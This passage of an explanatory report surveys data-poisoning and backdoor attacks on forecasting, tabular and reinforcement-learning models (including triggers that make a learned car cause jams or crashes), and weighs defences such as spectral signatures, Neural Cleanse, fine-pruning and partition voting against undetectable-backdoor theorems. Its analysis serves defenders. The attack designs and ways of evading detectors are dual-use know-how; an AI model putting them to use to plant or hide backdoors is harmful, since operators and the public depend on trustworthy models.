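In the longest test, the hump filled the first 396 steps. The researchers compared the rest of the forecast with the real data, so part of the 0.505 is ordinary forecasting error. The model's forecast was still further from the attacker's curve than in the tests with shorter forecasts, but it had moved about halfway towards that curve.

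However, BadTime assumes a stronger attacker than BackTime does. Its attacker is a dishonest outside trainer who can change the training procedure so that the few poisoned examples count for more. The attack was much weaker without this change, so the comparison doesn't show that someone who can only alter data could steer a 30-day forecast.

A customer who suspects the outside company could train the delivered model further on clean data. Xiang and colleagues tried this with TimesNet on three datasets. Further training on 5% of the original training data removed between 18% and 52% of the backdoor's effect. Using half the data removed 86% to 95%, but a customer would then be redoing much of the work it had paid for. The error on ordinary data stayed close to normal in every case, so a customer could not use it to tell whether the backdoor was gone.

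An attacker may also want the false curve to start some time after the trigger. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a false congestion forecast that affects the side roads half an hour after the trigger, the main road after an hour, and the streets around stations after two and a half hours. The paper's attack, TDBA, encodes the planned delay in the trigger and allows a different delay for each variable. In BackTime, the pattern has to follow the trigger immediately and on every chosen variable at once.

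The researchers again used 12-step forecasts and poisoned 3% of the points in time. On the weather data, the average distance from the pattern was 3.48 for the better of two versions and 23.22 for BackTime. The advantage was smaller on traffic data. On PEMS03, the better version scored 17.21 and a simple method that copies real stretches of data as triggers scored 18.61. The results table has no row for a clean model, so it is hard to tell how far the attack moved the forecasts.

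The experiments also show much less than the example with the three kinds of road. In a 12-step forecast, a seven-step pattern can be delayed by at most five steps, which is 25 minutes with a measurement every five minutes. One version of TDBA calculates the trigger from the future series with the pattern already inserted, so a live attacker would have to guess the rest of that series. The other version doesn't need the future series. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the attack can teach a model only one pattern at a time and doesn't transfer well between different kinds of data.

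### A classifier for lane changes

Some transport models classify what a driver is about to do rather than produce forecasts, and many have to satisfy physical limits. For example, a model that estimates the queue at a traffic light may have to be consistent with the shortest and longest time the light can stay green.

Such limits get in the way of the usual methods for designing poison, which calculate how the model responds to a tiny change in the data. Suppose the best green time for a junction is already at its minimum of ten seconds. Data with slightly less traffic then change nothing, while data with slightly more traffic lengthen the green time. The response depends on the direction of the change, so it has no single slope. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, calculate the slope separately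 for each direction. ("ITS" stands for intelligent transportation systems.)

The attacker chooses a target model and steers training towards it, as in the work of Suya and colleagues, but edits existing records instead of adding new ones. At each step, the attack picks the record with the most influence, changes it slightly in the best direction, and retrains the model. The researchers prove that the distance to the target shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step if the target is attainable and the distance is a bowl-shaped function of the data. The second condition may not hold for a real transport model.

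One test of the method used a linear SVM that predicts whether a car will change lanes. The SVM was trained on recorded vehicle movements from US Highway 101 and uses two features, the car's sideways speed and its distance from the car in front. When trained on clean data, it gave these features weights of −7.64 and −13.34. The attacker wanted to make the two weights equal and succeeded by slightly changing four records. An older method that relies on a single slope stopped before reaching that target.

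The attack used only four records, but the attacker had full knowledge of the model and its training data. The measure of success was the difference between the two weights, but making them equal changes the prediction only for cars near the decision boundary. Whether a wrong prediction causes harm depends on how another vehicle or a traffic system uses it.

Wang and colleagues note that transport data often come from phones and vehicles, so a dishonest user can easily contribute false records. But that user can falsify only their own journeys, and the attack involves choosing the most influential records in the whole dataset. An attacker without access to the database could not copy the experiment exactly and would have to use a less efficient version.

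### A car that causes traffic jams

Unlike a forecast or a classifier, a learned controller takes actions. One use is smoothing traffic, which can form stop-and-go waves even without an accident or obstacle. In one experiment, drivers on a circular track tried to keep the same speed, but small differences between them grew until cars were braking and accelerating in waves. Later work showed that a single automated car can smooth out the traffic. One way to train such a car is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and learns which ones earn the highest total reward.

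Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Stop-and-Go*, planted a backdoor in a traffic controller trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has no labels to falsify, so they first recorded what a clean controller did in ordinary situations. They then added trigger situations, each paired with a harmful acceleration or deceleration, and retrained the controller on the mixture. In this scenario, the attacker supplies the finished controller to its user.

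The trigger is a particular combination of speeds and positions of nearby vehicles. The attacker creates it by driving another car in a certain way, without touching the automated car's sensors. The values have to be physically possible, and the researchers chose ones close to ordinary traffic, so another driver might set off the backdoor by accident.

They tested two attacks in a traffic simulator, on circuits with one and two lanes:

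- In the congestion attack, the automated car brakes sharply when another car is close behind. The human driver in that car reacts late and has to brake even harder, which starts a wave. The wave travels backwards, away from the attacker, so its source is hard to find.
- In the insurance attack, the attacker slows down in front of the automated car, which accelerates as if the road ahead were clearing. It hits the attacker's car, and the attacker claims compensation. The trigger stays active until the crash because the gap between the cars keeps shrinking.

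Both attacks worked in the simulator. Without the trigger, the total reward fell by at most 1%, so an ordinary performance test would probably not reveal the backdoor. This is good evidence that a backdoor can control a series of actions as well as a single answer. It is weaker evidence about real roads, where cars usually have other safety systems and traffic varies far more than on a circuit.

### From roads and weather to freight

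Sales differ from the series in these experiments in ways that could help or hinder an attacker. A road sensor reporting every five minutes produces over 100,000 values a year, whereas weekly sales of one product produce 52. Many products also sell nothing in most weeks, so even a small trigger would be conspicuous. But promotions and holidays cause sudden jumps in sales, and a false jump could pass for one of these. A retailer may also train one model on thousands of products, which would give the attacker many more places to put the poison.

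The argument that poisoning can steer routing, dispatch and cargo screening still relies on scenarios like those in Hershkovitz's memorandum and on analogies with other models. A routing program compares alternatives, so a false forecast matters only if it changes their order. If the forecast is 50 minutes for one road and 58 for another, the attacker has to add more than eight minutes to the first forecast to divert a lorry. An attack that moves a forecast only halfway to its target might therefore fail to change the route, although it would still increase a stock order.

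Dispatch is closer to the stock example, because a company that forecasts parcels for each depot can shift drivers in small steps. A forecast that is too high for one depot leaves another short of drivers, even if the total forecast is correct.

Cargo screening resembles fraud detection. If a customs service trains a model on its inspection results, a smuggler could adapt the pay-first attack that F-Secure described for online shops by sending legal shipments with the same sender, route and description as a later illegal one. The attack may be slower in customs, because a shipment that nobody opens may never get a reliable label, and the smuggler can't choose which shipments inspectors open.

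### Would planners and stock limits contain the harm?

A retailer's ordinary rules would limit some of the damage, though the forecasting experiments did not include an ordering rule or a human planner. The retailer in the opening example subtracts the stock it already has before placing an order. If the forecast stays at 130 while real sales stay at 100, it buys 120 extra units once and then returns to ordering 400 at each delivery, so the surplus doesn't grow. If it ordered four times the forecast without subtracting its stock, it would gain another 120 unsold units at every delivery.

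A limit on stock reduces the harm further. If the retailer never holds more than five weeks of last year's average sales, the false forecast raises its stock to 500 units instead of 570. That limit would leave it short of safety stock if demand really rose to 130, so retailers tend to set such limits high. A surplus of 120 units mostly adds storage costs and ties up money if the goods keep, but much of it may go to waste if they are fresh food.

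Planners can also override a forecast that looks wrong, but they can't study 10,000 products every week. Checking only forecasts that have changed by more than half would miss a rise of 30%, while checking every change above 25% might mean reviewing 400 products in a normal week, most of which changed for good reasons. An override also corrects only one order, because the poisoned model remains in use and produces the same error for the next one.

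Forecasts that are too high tend to be corrected, because the retailer sees the unsold goods and trains the next model on the true sales. A forecast that is too low can persist, because it limits the sales the retailer records. The shop sells all 330 units in stock and records average sales of 82.5 a week, even though customers wanted 100. If the retailer trains the next model on these figures, the forecast stays too low even after the poisoned records are gone from the data, much as in the retraining loop in fraud detection. To prevent this, the retailer has to record when a product was sold out and estimate the sales it missed.

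Limits on single products are also weak against an attacker who spreads the increase across many products. A supplier that raises the forecasts for 50 of its products by 30 units each sells 6,000 extra units, while the average forecast across all 10,000 products rises by 0.15 units. Each order may look reasonable to the planner responsible for it, but the supplier's total would look less so. A planner who compares suppliers is therefore more likely to notice the attack than one who checks products individually.

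Minimum and maximum green times offer similar protection at traffic lights, because they limit how far a false forecast can change the signals. Each cycle could still be badly timed, and the queues might outlast the false forecast that caused them. Human intervention is least useful against the insurance attack, which may take only seconds. An emergency brake that works independently of the learned controller would be more likely to prevent that crash than a person watching from a control room.

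## Can a poisoned model be recognised before it is used?

Stock limits and emergency brakes reduce the harm from a wrong decision, but an operator would rather detect poisoning before using the model. A bank that trains its own fraud model can inspect every training record, while one that buys a finished model may have only the model to examine. Researchers have designed detectors for both situations, but mostly for images. On tabular data, these detectors find some simple triggers and miss many others. A dishonest trainer can also plant some backdoors that provably no practical test can detect.

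### Looking for unusual records

A range check finds out-of-range triggers but not uncommon combinations of common values, so an operator might try a general outlier detector, which considers all the features together. Isolation forest repeatedly splits the records at random and treats a record as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest. DBSCAN groups records that have enough close neighbours and treats the leftover records as unusual.

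Tajalli and colleagues tried both detectors on data they had poisoned with CatBack. Their census data contained 25,528 clean records and 520 poisoned ones. Isolation forest flagged 520 records, all of them clean. Picking 520 records at random would have caught about ten of the poisoned ones. This is probably because CatBack keeps poisoned records close to the most common values, so they may look more ordinary than many clean ones.

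DBSCAN flagged 94 of the poisoned records (18%) and 14,204 of the clean ones (56%). An operator who deleted every flagged record would lose more than half of the good data and raise the poisoning rate from 2% to 3.6%. On the forest data, DBSCAN did slightly better than chance, flagging 23% of the poisoned records and 14% of the clean ones, while isolation forest again caught none. Different settings might have improved DBSCAN's results, since a detector that flags over half of the clean data is poorly tuned.

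Both methods normally ignore the labels, although the label may be the oddest part of a poisoned record. A loan record with a low income and many missed payments is ordinary, but it becomes suspicious if it is labelled "repaid". An operator could compare each label with the labels of similar records, but this would also flag genuine exceptions and would miss clean-label poison.

### How internal activations expose a trigger

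A neural network processes each record in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The later layers tend to amplify whatever matters most for the decision. In a backdoored network the trigger matters a great deal, so poisoned records can stand out in these layers even if they look ordinary in the table. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this idea into a method for cleaning training data:

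1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take all the records with one label, such as "legitimate", and note their activations in a late layer.
3. Subtract the average list of activations from each record's list.
4. Find the direction in which the resulting lists vary most. If each list had only two numbers, the records would be points on a map, and this direction would be the long axis of the cloud of points.
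5. Measure how far each record lies from the average along this direction, and square the distance to get its score.
6. Remove the records with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could plausibly have added.
7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network on the remaining records.

Suppose 1,000 records carry the label "legitimate" and 50 of them are poisoned, a share *ε* of 0.05. Within each group, the activations have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the averages of the two groups are a distance *D* = 12 apart. The variance along the line between the groups is

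1 + *ε*(1 − *ε*)*D*²,

which comes to 7.84. It is still 1 in every direction at right angles to that line, so the main direction of variation runs from the clean group to the poisoned one. The overall average lies only 0.6 from the centre of the clean group. A record at that centre therefore scores 0.36, while one at the centre of the poisoned group scores about 130. Removing the top 75 records would take out practically all the poison and about 25 clean records.

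The method fails if the gap is too small. With *D* = 3, the poison raises the variance along the line only from 1 to 1.43. If business and private customers differ enough to produce a variance of 4 in another direction, the method follows that direction and removes the wrong records.

Tran and colleagues prove that the groups are separable if *D*² is at least 6*σ*²/*ε*, where *σ*² is an upper limit on the variance within each group. Separable means that some cut-off along the main direction leaves less than a share *ε* of each group on the wrong side. The condition requires a gap of about 11 standard deviations at a poisoning rate of 5%, about 24 at 1%, and about 258 for nine poisoned records among 100,000. A smaller gap may be enough in practice, but small amounts of poison are clearly harder to find this way. Targeted poisoning has no trigger for the network to amplify, so it may produce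 no gap at all.

The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 falsely labelled images, each with a small mark, to one class. One round of removal usually left ten or fewer of these in the data, although in the worst case it left 57 of 250. After retraining, the attack success rate was usually within about one percentage point of the rate for a network trained without poisoned images. The method did not work when applied directly to the pixels. It still worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into one class to make the clean images more varied, though a bank's legitimate transfers may vary more than that.

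Poisoned examples with no false label or visible mark are harder to find. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the spectral signatures defence found none of the 100 poisoned images in most tests, even though it could flag 135 images and was given the class to search. The activations of the poisoned images hardly differed from those of the clean ones.

### Spectral signatures on tables

Pleiter and colleagues applied the method to TabNet, using the 64 activations that feed its last layer. In most of their attacks, the poisoned records were clearly separate from the clean ones. The main exception was the in-range trigger on the collision data. That trigger made even a clean model predict the target class in most cases, so a poisoned model probably processes records containing it much like clean ones. With the in-range trigger on the forest data, the separation was less clear than in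 most other attacks, but still enough to tell the groups apart.

The researchers considered spectral signatures the most effective of the three defences they tried. However, they knew which records they had poisoned and could mark them in the charts. A real defender sees an unmarked distribution and has to decide whether a bump at one end comes from poisoned records or an unusual group of customers. In one test on the forest data, a class that the attacker had not targeted showed a similar bump.

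Against CatBack, the defence failed in more than 75% of cases, even though Tajalli and colleagues gave it the true poisoning rate. Most of its successes were on the bank-marketing data, their smallest dataset. The triggers probably explain why the results differ. Pleiter and colleagues set one to three features to fixed values, while CatBack can change many features by amounts that leave the record looking ordinary. The two teams share several members, and both tested the defence against their own attacks, so neither had much reason to adjust it until it worked. Attackers who know which defence an operator uses can often weaken it.

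The method can also discard much of the fraud data when fraud is rare, because Tran and colleagues remove the same number of records from every class. Suppose a bank has 1,000 frauds among 100,000 transfers and wants to allow for 500 poisoned records. It would delete 750 transfers from each class, including three-quarters of its known frauds. If the bank is worried about fraudsters getting their transfers approved, it would do better to clean only the "legitimate" class.

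XGBoost has no layers of activations to examine. A bank could train a neural network on the same table just to screen the records, then train XGBoost on those that remain. Neither team tested this.

### Searching a finished model for its trigger

A bank that buys a finished model can still look for a trigger by testing which changes to an input always lead to the same decision. For each class, the well-known method Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that moves nearly all inputs into that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, that change may be the trigger.

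To decide what counts as "much smaller", the method compares each class with the median. The score is

|size − median| / (1.4826 × *M*),

where *M* is the median distance from the median and 1.4826 is a standard scaling constant. A score above 2 is suspicious. Suppose a model has seven classes, and the smallest changes have sizes 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 12 and 2. The median is 10 and *M* is 1, so the last class scores 8/1.4826, or 5.4, and stands out.

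The comparison doesn't work with two classes, which is all that a decision such as "approve or block" has. If the sizes are 2 and 10, the median is 6, and both classes are 4 away from it. *M* is also 4, so both score 1/1.4826, or 0.6745. Any two different sizes, such as 2 and 1,000, give this same score, so neither class can reach the threshold of 2.

Tajalli and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse detected none of their backdoors in the CatBack tests, and they take this as evidence that the attack is stealthy. But 11 of their 12 backdoored two-class models scored between 0.66 and 0.68, close to the value the formula gives for any pair of sizes. Beatrix, a detector that looks for unusual correlations between activations, appears to have the same problem. It reports the logarithm of a similar score, and 11 of the 12 two-class models scored about −0.394, the logarithm of 0.6745. The tests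 would probably have given these results for an obvious backdoor too.

The two detectors could be tested fairly only on the forest data, which has seven classes. Both still missed the backdoor in all three neural networks. Neural Cleanse gave the backdoored models scores of 0.003, 0.005 and 1.52, but gave one clean model 1.91, making it look more suspicious than any of them.

Pleiter and colleagues note that a later method handles two classes, but they used a simpler search in their tests. They tried every plausible value of each feature, including values slightly out of range, and recorded how the predictions changed. This revealed a second difficulty, because a single important feature can determine the decision even in a clean model, and someone looking for a trigger would find legitimate patterns like this first. In the forest data, high elevations made a clean model consistently predict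 one type of tree cover. In the loan data, one value of the credit sub-grade pushed more than 90% of a clean model's predictions into one class.

The search worked better when the trigger was a single unimportant feature, such as the slope of the ground, because legitimate rules then produced no false positives. A trigger made of several features is much harder to find by trying values. With 60 features and 100 plausible values for each, there are 6,000 single values to test but about 34 billion combinations of values across three features.

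Some detectors that examine a finished model have done better, such as MNTD in the earlier tests on malware classifiers. But inspecting TabPFN-2.5 or TabICL cannot reveal the attack that Nassiri and colleagues studied, because the poison is in the operator's own rows of data.

### Repairing a model when a backdoor is suspected

An operator who suspects a backdoor but can't find its trigger can try to remove the backdoor by fine-pruning. The operator first runs clean records through the network and removes the neurons that respond least to them, hoping that some of these serve only the backdoor. The operator then trains the smaller network further on clean records to restore its accuracy.

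Pleiter and colleagues tested this on one FT-Transformer, trained on the forest data with a trigger in a single feature. Pruning alone cut the attack success rate from 99.7% to 1.7%, but clean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 70.2%. Further training on clean data raised clean accuracy to 92.1% and the attack success rate to 4.2%. The repaired model made about 70% more mistakes on ordinary cases than the backdoored one.

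The backdoor also involved neurons that were not idle. Clean accuracy began to fall while the attack still worked fully, and the attack's success rate started to drop only after the researchers had removed about a fifth of the neurons they were pruning. They had to remove half to eliminate the backdoor. Because they knew the trigger, they could track the success rate and stop at the right point, but an operator would have to guess. The operator would also need records known to be clean, of which the researchers used 20,000.

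Fine-pruning was much less reliable against CatBack. Tajalli and colleagues removed up to 90% of the neurons in the layers they pruned and then trained the networks further. The attack succeeded at least 93% of the time in every case before this treatment, and the table shows how often it succeeded afterwards.

| Data | FT-Transformer | SAINT |
|---|---|---|
| Census records | 25% | 84% |
| Bank marketing | 23% | nearly 100% |
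| Forest | 99% | 66% |
| Card transactions | 0.15% | 91% |
| Particle collisions | 64% | 78% |

On the forest data, pruning failed to remove the backdoor from the same kind of model that Pleiter and colleagues had repaired, and the model's accuracy on clean data fell to 79%. The type of trigger may explain the difference, since changing one feature probably involves fewer neurons than changing many. Some of the attack's remaining success may also be evasion, which pruning would not remove.

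Boosted trees have no neurons to prune, but a bank that trained its own XGBoost model and has enough clean records could train a new one instead.

### Detection in forecasting models

Forecasting models cause further problems for detectors. *TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 existing defences to forecasting and tested them on traffic, weather and electrical transformer data. The table gives results for the BackTime attack on one traffic dataset, averaged over three neural networks. A good defence keeps the error low on ordinary inputs and moves forecasts for triggered inputs away from the curve the attacker wants.

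| Defence | Ordinary error | Distance from the attacker's curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Spectral signatures | 18.7 | 15.2 |
| Fine-pruning | 18.7 | 19.7 |
| PDB, the best existing defence in this test | 19.0 | 22.4 |
| TimeGuard | 18.0 | 39.3 |

Spectral signatures barely helped because the method scores a whole stretch of data at once. The attacker had altered only 30% of the road sensors, so the untouched ones dominated the score. Methods that look for examples with an unusual training error failed because the poisoned examples soon had errors similar to those of the clean ones. Fine-pruning and PDB, which intervenes during training, helped somewhat but require clean data.

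Three other defences inspect each input just before the model uses it. Against BackTime, they scored a triggered input as more suspicious than a clean one between 39% and 55% of the time, depending on the detector and the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing.

TimeGuard, the researchers' own method, assesses each sensor's data separately. It starts training on the parts that look most reliable and gradually adds more. It needs no clean data, but it is a training method, so a customer can't use it to check whether a finished model is safe. The distance of 39.3 from the attacker's curve is close to the distance of about 36 that Lin and colleagues measured for clean models on the same dataset, although they used partly different networks. This suggests that little of the backdoor's effect remained. Against a simple random trigger, the distance rose from 17.8 to 104.7, but a forecast that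 far from the attacker's curve could also be far from the truth.

Xiang and colleagues describe E2ABL, a defence for models that classify time series rather than forecast them. It adds a second output to the network, which looks for backdoors and corrects false labels. The studies of tabular backdoors had no comparable tool designed for tables and instead used detectors from image research or general outlier methods. Pleiter and colleagues conclude that tables need their own defences.

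### What the undetectability theorem proves

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that improving detectors won't help find some backdoors, although in other cases a failed test might only mean that the detector needs improvement. Their two main results show how an attacker can evade different kinds of inspector.

The first result concerns an inspector who can only submit inputs and see the answers. The backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify with a matching public key. In the bank's loan model, some details of an application act as the message and others as the signature. The dishonest trainer adds a signature check to the model, and a valid signature overrides the normal decision. Without the secret key, finding an application that activates the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. Even someone who has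 seen several such applications can't produce a new one.

This construction works for any kind of model, including boosted trees. It assumes that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that these one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. The construction does not hide the signature check in the model's code, so an inspector who can read the code might notice it and reject the model. They still could not find an input that passes the check.

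The second result covers an inspector who sees everything, including the weights and the training data, and applies to two simple kinds of neural network. In the first, the trainer fills one layer with random numbers and trains only the layer after it. A dishonest trainer can follow this procedure exactly, on the correct data, and tamper only with the random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish the tampered model from an honest one unless it can also solve certain lattice problems, which are geometric puzzles that underlie newer forms of encryption. The proof for the second kind, which has one hidden layer, assumes that finding a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph (the planted clique problem) is infeasible. Spectral signatures can't detect these backdoors unless the method can also solve the underlying problems.

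These backdoors are easier for others to copy. In the first kind of network, the attacker activates the backdoor by adding the same secret change to any input, so anyone who sees one input with and without the change can reuse that change.

The theorem has important limits for a bank or a retailer. It concerns dishonest trainers rather than poisoned records, which the researchers say would probably be easier to detect because of spectral signatures. The result for an inspector who sees everything has not been extended to boosted trees or to networks in which training adjusts every layer, and the researchers call it a proof of concept.

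The first construction may also not fit in small tables, because a secure digital signature usually takes hundreds of bits and three freely chosen digits of a loan amount provide about ten. An attacker could shorten the signature, but a very short one could be guessed or appear by chance. The theorem also doesn't cover evidence that arrives after the model is in use. A bank that investigates defaulted loans may discover a pattern that no test of the model could have found.

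The later paper *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) addresses some of these gaps by studying models in a scrambled form that hides how they work. A customer could refuse to buy a model it can't read.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues also considered defences that don't involve detection. A trainer could give the customer a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed training program correctly. The customer would also have to control or verify the random numbers, because tampering with them is enough to plant the second kind of backdoor. This approach suits a customer who rents computing power, but it is much harder to apply when the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise to design the model.

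A customer cannot rely on further training to fix a model from a dishonest supplier. The researchers prove that a supplier can convert any neural network into one of similar size that makes identical decisions but doesn't change under ordinary further training. If a customer tries to retrain such a network and none of its weights change, the customer at least has a reason to reject it.

Another defence adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. A backdoor that depends on tiny changes may then stop working. The noise has to be larger than the attacker's change, whose size the defender usually doesn't know, and too much noise makes ordinary decisions worse. It is also unclear how to make a small random change to a category such as "renting" on a loan application.

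In response to the undetectability theorem, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the defender ignore the model's answer for a suspicious case and work out a new one from its answers to other, randomly chosen cases. This is possible because a backdoored model is still accurate on most inputs.

Suppose the true cost of an insurance customer is a linear function of the features, so it changes at a constant rate along any straight line. A model predicts a cost of €20 for a suspicious customer. The defender picks two random points on a line through that customer, one and two steps away, and the model predicts €130 and €160. Costs along this line rise by €30 per step, so the suspicious customer should cost about €100. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the estimates, in case a few of the other predictions are also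 false. Each point, taken alone, must look like an ordinary random case, because the attacker may have corrupted everything near the suspicious customer.

The defence needs no labelled data to compute its answer, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of features. But small errors in the model grow when the defender extrapolates along a line. In the basic version of the theorem, the final answer is within *δ* of a clean reference model if the error is below *δ*/(20*n*) at most points, where *n* is the number of features. With 20 features and a tolerance of €100, the model would have to be within €0.25 of a linear rule for most customers. Real insurance costs are far less predictable than that. The proof also assumes that customers are spread evenly over the range of possible features.

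A second method produces a complete clean model. It applies when the features are yes-or-no answers and the true labels are close to a simple function, such as a shallow decision tree. The defender uses the delivered model only to find which combinations of features matter, then estimates their weights from fresh data with correct labels. The attacker's choices have practically no influence on the final model. A customer with enough fresh data could also train a model from scratch, but this method can take less work.

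All these guarantees depend on how labels are determined in the real world and require no trust in the supplied model. They are therefore strong where their assumptions hold, but nobody knows whether fraud or loan defaults follow such simple rules. The researchers present their theorems as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real systems.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also compare their work with a paper by Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu from the same year, which treats the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses the true rule, the case to be decided is drawn at random, and a defence is possible for only some kinds of rule. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues assume instead that the attacker picks the case but has no control over the rule. Their version is closer to fraud, where the criminal chooses which transfer to send.

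## What limits the damage when poison goes unnoticed?

Finding no poison doesn't prove that there is none, so some defences assume that poisoned records get through. Some training methods limit how much influence a small number of records can have, and in some cases this limit is proven. Checks and limits outside the model can reduce the losses from a wrong decision, whatever caused it.

### Many models and one vote

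Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data so that each record can influence only one of many models. A bank would use the method like this:

1. A fixed formula (a hash function) turns each training record into a number, which assigns the record to one of *k* groups.
2. The bank trains a separate model on each group.
3. All *k* models vote on each new transfer, and the majority decides.

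Suppose 50 models, each trained on a separate group of records, vote on a fraudulent transfer, with 38 voting to block it and 12 to approve it. An inserted record enters only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Changing 13 votes would produce a 25 to 25 tie. If the bank blocks transfers when the vote is tied, no set of 13 inserted records can change this decision, whatever they contain. If the bank approves tied transfers, the decision is protected against up to 12 inserted records.

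Deleting a record counts the same as inserting one. Altering a record counts twice, because it can move the record from one group to another, so the bank in the example is safe against only six altered records.

The guarantee holds whatever the poisoned records look like, so it also covers targeted poisoning and backdoors. For a backdoor, it depends on how clean models would have voted on the transfer with its trigger. The guarantee also works in reverse, so if 45 of the 50 models approve a transfer, the bank knows that removing any 19 training records would not have changed the decision. The bank could send transfers approved by a narrow majority to a human reviewer.

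The proof requires that each model's training depend only on its own group of records. Levine and Feizi even calculated separate constants for rescaling the data in each group. A bank's features can break this rule, because one extra transfer changes the customer's average, which then appears in later records in several groups. Putting all of a customer's records in the same group would avoid the problem, as long as no feature combines data from several customers. The guarantee would then apply to a number of poisoned accounts instead of poisoned records.

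This would help against the fraudsters that Paladini and colleagues simulated, who controlled 30 accounts and, with limited knowledge, got up to about 114 frauds into the training data. Even if all the models agree, a guarantee against 114 inserted records requires at least 228 models, while a guarantee against 30 corrupted accounts requires at least 60.

### What the vote costs

With more models, each one learns from fewer records. The table shows how this affected Levine and Feizi's results on images. The last column gives the number of records an attacker could insert or delete with at least half of the test images still guaranteed to keep their correct label.

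| Training data | Models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Guaranteed number of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
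| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Many published attacks use more poison than these guarantees cover. The guarantee for photographs covers nine records, or 0.018% of the training set. The smallest successful tabular backdoor in tests by Pleiter and colleagues used 37 records, and the StingRay attack on a malware detector used 77 on average. Even the guarantee for digits, which are unusually easy to learn, covers only 448 records, or 0.75% of the data, while Khan and Abusaqer's attacks on digits started at 5%.

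The guarantee is a worst case, however, because it assumes that a single poisoned record is enough to change a model's vote. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) tested attacks larger than the guarantee covers, using 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes. With 16 models, the guarantee covers at most eight poisoned records. When 32 images were poisoned with a large black square, the attack succeeded 23% of the time against the 16 models' combined vote and 70% of the time against a single model. With 384 poisoned images, it succeeded about 97% of the time with the vote and 98% without. A one-pixel trigger was much harder to learn. With 1,281 poisoned images, it worked 67% of the time on a single model and 0.35% of the time on the 16 models.

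Splitting the data leaves the share of poison in each group about the same but reduces the number of poisoned records each model trains on. Voting among the models should therefore help most against attacks that need a minimum number of poisoned records, as the backdoors in language models seemed to, and less against attacks whose success depends on the share.

Accuracy fell sharply in this test as more models voted. A single model identified 52.5% of the photographs correctly, three models 35.9%, and 16 models 18.3%. Computing time was less of a problem. Wang and Feizi used smaller networks for the vote, so training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single model. But classifying 50,000 images took 119 seconds instead of 15.

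Fraud detection may suffer more than these figures show, because fraud is rare. If a bank has 1,000 known frauds and divides its data among 50 models to protect against poisoned records, each model learns from about 20 of them. If a new type of fraud has 14 known cases, at most 14 models learn from it. The other 36 or more may outvote them, and the bank would then miss real frauds of that type.

A much better guarantee of this kind may be impossible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a model needs *n* clean records to learn to decide a case, a training set of *N* records can tolerate only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones. If a model needs 10,000 clean records, a training set of 300,000 would tolerate roughly 30 poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the models learn from as few records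 as possible.

Tests on tabular data are scarce. In *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022) combined the votes of up to 21 random forests and flipped training labels at random. On Android malware data, flipping 35% of the labels cut a single forest's accuracy from 98.8% to 76.3%, but the accuracy of 21 forests fell only from 97.1% to 96.2%. On spam data, the 21 forests were less accurate than the single forest before any labels were flipped (90.1% against 94.9%), and they were still slightly less accurate with 10% flipped.

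Anisetti and colleagues did not test backdoors or targeted attacks. They also redistributed the records so that every forest had the same number. An inserted record can therefore move others to a different forest, so Levine and Feizi's guarantee doesn't apply. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (2024) names only one earlier study that had tested a defence for tree ensembles against attacks on overall accuracy. A bank that uses XGBoost therefore has little evidence about how well defences work.

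### Voting across time

*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) bounds the damage by how long the attacker is active rather than by how many records they poison, since some attackers can create as many records as they like. The operator trains one model on each month's data and lets the models from, say, the last 24 months vote. An attacker active during only two calendar months can corrupt only two of those models, even with a million records. A vote that would have been 18 to 6 becomes 16 to 8 at worst.

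The test used 191,939 news headlines, which the models had to sort into 41 categories. With 24 monthly models, the guarantee held for a sizeable share of the headlines against attacks that had begun no more than 8 to 11 months earlier, or had lasted no more than 6 to 9 months. Accuracy fell slightly, but it was only 54% to begin with. The method adds little training work because the operator trains only one new model each month.

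The method relies on dates that the attacker can't falsify. A bank knows when a transfer took place, but it would need to date each record by its latest change. Otherwise, a fraudster who persuades customer support to "correct" old records could poison several years' models in one afternoon. An attacker who takes out loans and repays them over two years would also get around the defence.

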